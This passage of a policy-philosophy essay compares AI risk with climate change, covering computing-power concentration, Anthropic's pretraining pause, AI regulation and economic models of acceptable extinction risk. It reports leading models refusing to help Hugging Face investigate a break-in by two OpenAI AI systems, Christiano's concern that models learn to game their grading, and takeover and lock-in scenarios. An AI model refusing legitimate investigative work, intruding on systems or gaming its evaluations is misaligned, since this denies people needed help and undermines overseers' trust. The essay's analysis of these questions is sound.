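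Responsibility for an AI disaster could be much easier to assign than responsibility for climate change. If a company released a system that its own tests had shown to be dangerous, and people died within the year, the case would closely resemble the familiar kind, even though the company did not intend the deaths. Slower harms are more like Case 6. An employer who automates one job, or a user who shares one fabricated video, contributes almost nothing to the collapse that Kasirzadeh describes. Giving up a chatbot in protest might be as ineffective as going to Albany with a rifle, and pressing for competent regulation would be the better response. People who fear for their own lives have the same reason to delegate AI safety as to delegate policing. They need a moral argument about future people only if the danger will come after their own lifetimes.

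Jamieson's position has become more flexible. In *Responsibility and climate change*, he recommends using whichever conceptions of responsibility help to explain and guide people's responses. This allows us to blame a careless laboratory while treating a million careless users as a political problem.

### The different agents behind "we"

Di Paola's main criticism is of how Gardiner uses the word "we". He finds that in Gardiner's 2011 book it sometimes means individuals, and at other times the affluent, the present generation, national institutions or all of humanity. Gardiner uses it this way because he wants to describe a pattern of motivation they share, in which individuals, businesses and governments all act on concerns that do not reach far in space or time.

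Di Paola accepts that the pattern is realistic but denies that everyone who follows it is equally at fault. Businesses have obligations first to their living shareholders, and governments first to their living citizens and perhaps the next couple of generations. Many people think individual morality is impartial, so an individual may have less excuse for ignoring distant people than an official whose job is to serve a particular public. Anyone calling for wider concern therefore has to justify it separately for businesses, governments and individuals.

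Gardiner says the view that businesses may ignore other people's moral claims is untenable, "although sadly common". He thinks anyone who limits concern to two or three generations must explain why it would be acceptable to take modest benefits and leave severe harms to people who come later. These are good replies to an extreme position. A company can put its duty to earn money for shareholders first and still have other duties, such as not poisoning its neighbours. But Gardiner's replies do not answer Di Paola's point that blame and remedies may differ from one agent to another.

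Chatonsky's question about AI, whether it will be "the risk we chose not to see", has the same problem. Many people already say that AI development is too fast, so it is hard to accuse them of not seeing the risk. The "we" also includes people who have made different choices, such as an investor who finances a campaign against regulation, a minister who knows about the danger but wants the next data centre built at home, and a worker who uses a chatbot because an employer requires it. Telling all of them to care more about the future would ignore that only some of them can change how AI develops.

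## How many actors would have to act together

Few people can influence how the most capable AI systems are developed, while almost everyone who heats a home or drives a car adds to climate change. If the difference is as large as it looks, AI risk involves much less of what Gardiner calls fragmentation of agency. The heads of the leading AI companies could meet in one room, and two governments could compel nearly all of them to keep an agreement. But the number of actors depends on whether one counts the makers of a dangerous product or its users, and even a small group can fail to act together.

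### Who controls the computing power

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, need enormous numbers of specialised chips, so shares of computing power are a rough guide to who could build a dangerous system. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimated these shares for the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. It estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably more than 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000, out of roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. The AI laboratories of Google and Meta may together have used another 15 per cent of the world total.

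Together these five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest ran smaller language models, or recommender systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. A company that uses its chips to sell advertisements is not about to build a superintelligence, so shares of computing power make the number of developers who matter look larger than it is. But the company could redirect its chips, so an agreement to limit AI would have to cover them too.

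Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC carries out about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chip manufacturing. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Lin points out in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that the United States and its allies also control many lesser-known inputs.

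Among countries, the United States has by far the most AI computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts its advantage over China at about nine to one, while the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at about seven to one. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. The campus is one of the biggest in China, though two others probably match or slightly exceed it. They estimated its electrical capacity from the cooling units visible in satellite images and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. By their estimate, the campus has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips, about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

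China's models lag much less than its chips do. Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter because the companies publish the weights, the numbers that training produces. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored as well to when the open-weight model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and a proprietary model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The true gap may be longer, because developers can reach a score privately before they release anything.

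Moonshot cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. A handful of companies can create a new capability, but thousands of organisations may be able to use it within a few months. An agreement among those companies could therefore prevent a capability from appearing, but could do much less about one that already existed.

### Counting polluters or producers

Climate change also looks more concentrated when one compares shares of emissions. EDGAR, the European Commission's emissions database, attributes about 29 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 to China, 11 per cent to the United States, 8 per cent to India, 6 per cent to the European Union and 5 per cent to Russia. More than 150 other countries produced the rest.

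In a 2014 study, Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute traced emissions back to the companies and states that extracted the fuel or made the cement. He attributed 63 per cent of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions between 1751 and 2010 to 90 producers. The think tank InfluenceMap now maintains his data as the Carbon Majors database. It links 57 producers to 80 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement between 2016 and 2022, and 36 producers to just over half of the 2023 total.

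| Activity | Largest actors | Their share |
|---|---|---|
| **Making the most advanced chips** | 1 company | About 90% |
| **Owning AI computing power, end of 2025** | 5 companies | 71% |
| **Using AI computing power, end of 2025** | 5 developers | Under 50% |
| **Emitting greenhouse gases, 2024** | 4 countries and the EU | About 59% |
| **Supplying the fuel and cement behind carbon dioxide emissions, 2023** | 36 producers | Just over 50% |

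People who contrast AI with climate change usually count the producers of AI but the users of fossil fuel. If they counted producers in both cases, they would compare perhaps ten AI developers with a few dozen fuel companies, a much smaller difference than that between ten developers and eight billion consumers. AI would also look dispersed if they counted its users. Users are often the right people to count for the gradual harms that Kasirzadeh describes, because those harms come from what millions of people and firms do with AI.

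Climate change would still be hard to stop if only the producers had to act together. Most of the emissions Heede traced came from customers burning the fuel, and customers who lose one supplier will look for another. If an oil company withdraws 100 barrels from the market and its rivals supply 60 more, consumption falls by only 40. Governments also own 25 of the 36 producers, so the people who would have to agree are often those who already attend climate talks, and some of these governments depend on the revenue.

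Oil producers can act together when it pays. OPEC's members have restricted output for decades, with mixed success, to keep prices up. Their small number helped them to organise, but they also had a shared interest in doing so.

### What one developer's restraint achieved

Many people inside the AI companies think no developer can slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They say every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, arguing that work on preventing risks needs time to keep up with what AI models can do.

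On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had already delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

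The next day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. By that estimate, Anthropic gave up about 17 days of pretraining for each day that dangerous capabilities were postponed.

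That ratio is an imperfect measure of rivalry, because Anthropic stopped only one stage of work on one model and continued its other research. Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has committed to 14 days as an experiment. In Lifland's model, keeping that wait throughout the period of rapid progress that the group expects would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They explain that the effect is modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only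 slightly worse.

To isolate the effect of rivals, suppose that five developers, A to E, would reach a dangerous capability after 24, 25, 26, 28 and 30 months, and that any of them can choose to wait six months.

| Who waits six months | First to reach the capability | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | A, in month 24 | None |
| **A** | B, in month 25 | 1 month |
| **A and B** | C, in month 26 | 2 months |
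| **A, B and C** | D, in month 28 | 4 months |
| **A, B, C and D** | A and E, in month 30 | 6 months |

If developer A pauses for six months, the world gains only one month of delay because other developers continue. Climate change is different because the harm depends on total emissions. If one of five equal polluters stops, pollution falls by a fifth even if nobody follows, unless rivals expand to take its customers. An AI agreement therefore needs fewer parties than a climate agreement, but nearly all capable developers have to join. The total number matters less than de Neufville and Baum's point that one capable developer can defeat everyone else's restraint.

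Restraint may also change what rivals do, which the example leaves out. If B and C learn mainly by copying A, they will slow down when A does. Amodei hopes Anthropic can influence rivals more deliberately, by demonstrating responsible practices that competition for staff and customers then pushes them to adopt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has to stay near the front to exert this influence, and that its presence there encourages others to race. He also quotes Amodei's description of a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Each leading company can truthfully say that others would carry on without it, but this remains true partly because every company acts on that belief.

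A government could solve the problem among American companies by binding all of them at once. People disagree about whether it would also need China's agreement. Parrack thinks the United States could slow down and still keep an advantage, because its greater computing power will increasingly give it more AI researchers and workers, whatever happens to its lead of a few months. He considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. If five companies split America's nine units of computing power equally, each would have only 1.8 to China's one.

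Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so China would have to take part. The disagreement is largely about how long it takes to make a superintelligent system safe. One government could provide a few extra months if that were enough, but at least two would have to agree if it takes a decade.

### The Montreal Protocol

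The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows what a small group of producers can achieve when agreement is in their interest. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans that were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. About twenty companies made most of the world's supply. DuPont made roughly a quarter and had only four American competitors. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed initially. The treaty could take effect once eleven parties that accounted for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

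Small numbers made the talks manageable, but the United States also had an unusually strong reason to act. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett reports American government estimates that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits worth $3,575 billion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost. PD2, the condition that each party does better by polluting no matter what the others do, was therefore false for the United States. Anthropic's position is very different, because its own restraint gained only a few days.

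The negotiators also made it costly for countries to stay out of the treaty. Parties agreed not to trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so a company could not escape the limits by moving to one of those countries and exporting from there. From 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for the move away from CFCs. DuPont earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue from CFCs and expected to sell the substitutes. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, earn nearly all their money from AI models, and nobody has a safer substitute for the capabilities their customers want.

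The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, and an AI treaty could do the same with chips. A few allied countries control the supply, so they could refuse to sell to any country that stayed outside. But the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so China would lose little by refusing to join. To give China a reason to sign, the United States might have to offer chips that it now withholds, and so give up some of the lead that makes it feel safe.

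Checking compliance would also be harder than it was for CFCs, which officials could add up from factory and customs records. Cottier and Bye show that satellites can find a large data centre, but their 90 per cent range for Horinger's computing capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If a treaty limited the site to 70,000, satellite images could not reliably show whether China was complying, so inspectors would have to go inside.

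### The rules that bind developers now

No treaty limits how capable American and Chinese developers may make their AI systems, but these developers face binding rules at home and in the markets where they sell.

The European Union has the broadest rules. Its AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world that offer their models in the EU. Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and protect the models against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models itself and restricting their sale. It can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On revenue of $45 billion a year, roughly the rate that Epoch AI reported for Anthropic in May 2026, the largest fine would be $1.35 billion. Anthropic had agreed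 to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent computing power from xAI, so the power to keep a model out of the European market is probably a stronger threat than a fine.

The duty to report serious incidents is less certain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says the duty's scope depends on a disputed definition. OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and LawAI thinks doubt about the law may be part of the reason.

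The United States has no comparable federal law. President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted it to make testing for the gravest risks mandatory. A Republican and a Democrat in Congress had already drafted a Great American AI Act, and OpenAI had published a federal framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's framework. In August the White House presented companies with a plan for the government to examine new models for 30 days before release, but participation is voluntary, according to Cain's *China has subverted the AI race* (2026). California's SB 53 binds large developers but is mild.

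The US government can still act quickly under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Cain reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and that an export-control order suspended access to it until 1 July. The suspension lasted longer than the two to three days that the AI Futures Project attributes to Anthropic's voluntary delay, but it blocked access to a finished model and did not stop research.

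Since August 2023, China has required companies to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public any generative AI service that could influence opinion. These rules largely concern the content a system produces. They exempt systems that an organisation develops and uses but does not offer to the public in China.

That exemption matters because the greatest danger may arise before companies release anything. A developer could use an unreleased model to build a better one, which would build another, while the public saw only older versions. Amodei wants the US government to be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial release. Lifland supports this power but expects arguments over every decision, because nobody can yet measure the risks well.

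### A few people deciding for everyone

Gardiner worries about fragmented agency because nobody is in a position to decide for humanity. In AI, a small group might be in that position, and everyone else would have little say. Anthropic, for example, decided on a six-week delay and could equally have decided on none. If five companies and two governments agreed on a pace for AI development, they would have solved a cooperation problem, but people elsewhere could reasonably object that nobody had consulted them.

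The parties to such an agreement could also use it to protect themselves from competition. A rule that stopped anyone from training a model larger than today's best would reduce the danger, but it would also keep new competitors out. One test in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* is whether an intervention avoids creating a new regulatory apparatus that could concentrate power in a few companies. By the same reasoning, a regulator should be wary when the leading developers all welcome the same rule.

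Governments are a greater danger because they have armies. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* observes that soldiers and civil servants restrain a president partly because they have their own values and interests. Someone who orders a crime needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. That restraint could disappear if AI systems did the work of soldiers and civil servants. LawAI suggests that major government uses of AI should need Congress's approval, much as senior officials need the Senate's.

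Most countries would have no part in these decisions. Australia, Italy and South Korea are wealthy American allies, yet in *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) found no major publicly known concentration of AI chips operating in any of them. They think the countries with data centres will shape who controls AI and what values it reflects, so they want democracies to work together to build more data centres, faster. Their plan would give more governments a say in AI, and also a reason to want it developed quickly.

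Open-weight models protect their users in a different way, because no distant company can change the terms or switch the model off. Cain describes how the New York company Hugging Face tried to investigate a break-in by two of OpenAI's AI systems in July 2026. The leading American models refused to help because their safeguards treated the investigation like an attack, so the company's staff used a Chinese model on their own machines. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives gentler examples, such as a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. But nobody could switch off an open-weight model that turned out to be dangerous, either. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one.

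Concentrated control of AI makes both restraint and domination possible. Gardiner's global constitutional convention would at least address both, since it would limit public authority as well as create it. But the few actors who now control AI would give up power by taking part, and they need a convention less than scattered polluters do because they can already make a deal without one.

### Whether cheaper training will spread control again

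If the cost of training keeps falling, today's small group may grow. Suppose that a model able to help someone make a biological weapon costs $1 billion to train, and that better methods and chips cut that cost by two-thirds each year. It would cost $111 million after two years and about $12 million after four. Thousands of organisations could afford that, so an agreement among five companies would no longer be enough.

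The most capable models may become more expensive. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, and that experts think a leading model could need millions by 2030. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. After five years they would use about 80 per cent of the total. Epoch AI doubts that growth can continue at this pace unless AI transforms the economy, but even a slower version of this trend would leave fewer companies able to compete at the frontier.

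Control of AI can therefore spread and concentrate at the same time, and the number of actors who would have to act together depends on which systems are dangerous. If systems become dangerous at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a weapon, falling costs will eventually put them within many people's reach. If a system is dangerous because it is far ahead of all others, as with one that could overpower every army, the number of actors will stay small. Wide access also matters less if the leading developers can use their newer systems to defend against older ones.

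Evidence on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is mixed. In Raschka's figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, with no clear trend. Mozilla estimates that the length of task an open model can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. But Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users, and argues that the long-term result depends more on economics than on ability. Moonshot and its rivals would have to keep paying for larger training runs while giving away the resulting models.

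General test scores cannot show how many actors would have to act together, because a model may match a rival's average score and still lack the skill that makes the rival dangerous. Researchers would need to track the lag for particular dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks or doing AI research without human help, and the cost of training a model that has them. If the lag for those skills is also about four months, the leading companies could still prevent a new danger by not building a model that poses it. Once they released such a model, they would have about four months before others had one too.

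## Who would bear the harm, and how soon

A dangerous AI capability might spread from one company to many within months, whereas the seas will take centuries to finish rising. The difference matters because people can pass a harm on only if it arrives after they have collected the benefits. If AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years, the people now deciding how to build it would be among the victims. That gives them a reason for caution, but people do risk their own lives when the possible reward is large enough.

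### How fast AI is improving

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November, according to *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, beating the earlier trend. The previous high was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the gain equaled about four months of progress at the old rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record later that month. The index shows that progress is fast, but no score on it marks the point at which a system becomes dangerous.

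Google DeepMind has given two accounts of whether AI is speeding up its own development. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But in late November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if each improvement is harder to find than the last and AI's help offsets the added difficulty.

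Forecasts vary by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before, and AI has advanced a great deal since the 2023 survey. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (2025), AI automates its own research during 2027, though some of the scenario's writers expected this to take longer.

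In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His expert judgement deserves attention, but it cannot establish a date for an event with no precedent.

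Even the slower forecasts put most of the danger within the lifetimes of people now alive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. At that rate, about 186 million people, roughly 2 per cent of the world's population, will die in the next three years, so nearly everyone alive today would face a takeover that came three years from now. By 2047 deaths would reach about 1.3 billion, which would still leave most of today's population alive. This is a reason to doubt that PIP2, the condition that each generation does better for itself by polluting, holds for an AI catastrophe, and it does not apply to rising seas.

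### Whether a near disaster would help

Gardiner is skeptical of a similar hope about the climate in a chapter called *Saved by Disaster?*. The hope is that the threat of abrupt change might end political inertia, because such a change could strike the people who caused it, whereas gradual warming allows each generation to leave the worst to its successors. He examines two cases.

In the case Gardiner calls On the Cards, present people can no longer avoid an abrupt climate change. They have a strong motive to adapt, for instance by building sea walls, but no new motive to cut emissions that will do their damage later. In Open Window, present people can still affect what happens to them, so they have a reason to cut emissions. But they will count only the effects during their own lifetimes, which may not be large enough to justify much action.

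Fear of an imminent disaster can lead people to choose the wrong remedy. Suppose a government can pay for either of two responses to the same threat.

| | Cost now | Harm prevented in the next 30 years | Harm prevented later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lasting cure** | 10 | 15 | 60 |
| **Temporary patch** | 3 | 15 | 0 |

If living people count only the next 30 years, the cure brings them a net gain of 5 and the patch a net gain of 12. They choose the patch, although the cure would be worth 65 to everyone together. In a short essay, Gardiner (2013) predicts a similar choice about geoengineering. As the climate worsens, he expects the current generation to press for a quick technological fix that holds off the worst until that generation has "exited the scene".

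Gardiner also thinks that worsening conditions could start an intergenerational arms race, in which successive generations face the tragic choice of emitting more to protect themselves. Unlike rival states, each generation would be protecting itself against conditions its predecessors created, and the people it harmed could not respond.

DeCanio and Fremstad hoped that governments would cooperate on climate once they saw it as a threat to their survival. Gardiner objected that a government in that position will do what protects it soonest, which may be to burn more fuel.

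### An arms race between generations over AI

Gardiner's chapter is about climate change, and the application to AI here is not his. It might go like this:

1. People alive now release AI models that make cyberattacks and engineered diseases easier. Nobody can recall the models, so some of the danger is already on the cards.
2. To protect themselves, the same people put more capable AI systems in charge of computer networks, policing and military defence. The protection works for as long as they live.
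3. Their successors inherit the arrangement. They cannot switch the systems off without exposing themselves to the original danger, and any hidden flaw in the systems is now their problem.
4. When the defences begin to fail, the successors hand over still more control. They may be justified in doing so, but the people after them will have even less.

The third step is the most doubtful. Extra carbon emitted in self-defence harms everyone who comes later, but a good defence against cyberattacks could benefit them. If AI helps engineers find and repair a software flaw, later users do not have to repair it themselves. The steps lead to an arms race between generations only if the defences carry a risk that grows over time or as people come to depend on them.

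The rounds could also come months apart instead of decades. Then the people who handed over control would live with the result themselves, and the sequence would resemble the race between developers more than anything in Gardiner's chapter. His warning about patches and cures applies at any speed. A company that fears a takeover within three years has good reason to pay for whatever keeps its current systems under control, but little selfish reason to ask whether the method will work on the systems of 2060.

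### How much risk greater wealth could justify

People will accept even a near danger if they expect to gain enough by doing so. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) uses standard economic theory to ask how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of AI.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. In Jones's model, a person who consumes c in a year gets utility

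u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

where death has a utility of zero and the constant ū makes life worth living. The larger γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. When γ is greater than 1, utility can never exceed ū, so even infinite wealth has a limited value. When γ equals 1, log c replaces the fraction and utility has no ceiling. American policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year, and Jones sets ū to match.

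In his simplest case, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Since a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, that risk is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the gain. But life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people grow richer. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10 per cent gain.

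When γ is 1, people reach that point only after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have accepted a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. When γ is 2, they reach it after four and a half years, when their consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the total risk is 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, the cost starts at 12 per cent of consumption and they should not use the AI at all.

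Jones then considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. It may also cut the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent. He also considers an extreme case in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking.

| | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
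|---|---|---|---|---|
| **γ = 1.01** | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| **γ = 2** | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| **γ = 3** | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones thinks values of γ above 1 are more plausible. With those values, greater wealth alone justifies only a small risk, but longer lives justify a large one. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year and adds the 1 per cent death rate, so a constant stream of good years is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Exchanging 50 years for 67 is worthwhile at any risk below 25 per cent, even if nobody gets richer. In later slides, Jones (2025) reasons that only the total risk of death matters, whether the cause is cancer or AI.

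Concern for future people sometimes reverses this result. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent when γ is 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 per cent, because later generations would live longer too. Part of that increase comes from Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

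These figures treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would reject this, and that rejecting it could lead to lower cut-offs. Growiec and Prettner (2025) also warn in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the value of γ in such models, including their own, describes how one person trades consumption between different times and does not necessarily describe how much risk humanity should take with its existence.

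### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, he calculates that they would live for about another 1,400 years. Launching it would raise life expectancy as long as x, the chance that it kills everyone, is below about 97 per cent, because (1 − x) × 1,400 is then greater than 40.

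The 97 per cent figure is the risk of death below which the gamble lengthens the average life, but someone could still prefer a safe 40 years to a 4 per cent chance of 1,400. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. His later calculations allow for this reluctance, and for people who care less about years in the distant future. The 97 per cent also depends on extraordinary medical success. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

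Even people willing to take the gamble might do better to wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction from launching it is 20 per cent now, 15 per cent after one year and 13 per cent after two, and that 2.5 per cent of people die each year in the meantime. A person's chance of living to see a successful launch is 80 per cent now, 82.9 per cent after one year (0.85 × 0.975) and 82.7 per cent after two. Someone who cares only about that chance would wait one year, but someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would wait at least two, because the second year cuts the risk of extinction by another 2 percentage points.

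Bostrom finds that the best delay for people alive today is often a few months or years. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to develop the system quickly and then pause before using it widely, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He assumes that safety research will advance fastest once researchers can study the actual system. The strategy seems reasonable if they can keep the system contained during the pause, but less so if competition or theft forces an early launch.

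The best delay also depends on a person's age. If superintelligence added 20 years to every life, a person with 10 years left would gain from launching it at any risk below 67 per cent, but a person with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25 per cent. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to hurry. A grandmother might want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but he notes that they might want to hurry so that she can benefit. Generations can therefore conflict even when everyone involved is already alive. If older people make most of the decisions, they could impose a risk on the young that the young would refuse.

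In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. Haggstrom is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe could kill him before he is 65, so he is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom sets out to serve. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving development into secret military programmes. In the forum version of the paper, he adds that he left out the analysis of what would be best for humanity's long-term survival.

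That omission makes the paper useful for testing Gardiner's account. In the pure intergenerational problem, living people impose a harm they will never suffer, whereas in Bostrom's calculations they would suffer it fully and might still choose to run the risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

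### How much safety living people should want

People can accept some risk from AI and still try to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks how much people who care only about themselves should pay for safety.

American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per head. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. Selfish people should then spend 15.8 per cent of national output on safety every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 per cent.

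If they also valued a future population as large as today's, they should spend 29.5 per cent, and the risk would fall to 0.56 per cent. Concern for later people therefore almost doubles the spending but lowers the risk by only about another tenth of a percentage point, because the most effective spending comes first. Even if they cared only about themselves, living people should want most of the protection that future people would get.

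Nobody knows how well safety spending works, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Averaged across them, selfish people should spend 8.1 per cent of output. In a third of the simulations they should spend nothing, mainly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They add that a democratic government could not follow arguments that demand extreme sacrifices from present people for the distant future.

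If these estimates are even roughly right, indifference to future people cannot be the main reason for spending so little on AI safety, because people are failing to protect themselves. Competition between developers, free riding between countries and disbelief in the danger are better explanations, and all three can operate within a single generation.

### Extinction and lock-in

If AI killed everyone, no later generations would exist to suffer the consequences of what living people had done. Extinction would still be a disaster for the living, and their fear of it offers a protection that victims of rising seas lack.

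Value lock-in occurs when one set of aims, or one regime, becomes so firmly entrenched that later people cannot change it. Suppose a government uses AI systems to watch its citizens, command its army and run its courts, and these systems will obey only people who share the founders' ideology. People might be born under the regime for centuries. Much like the later generations in Gardiner's model, they would exist and suffer from a decision made before they were born.

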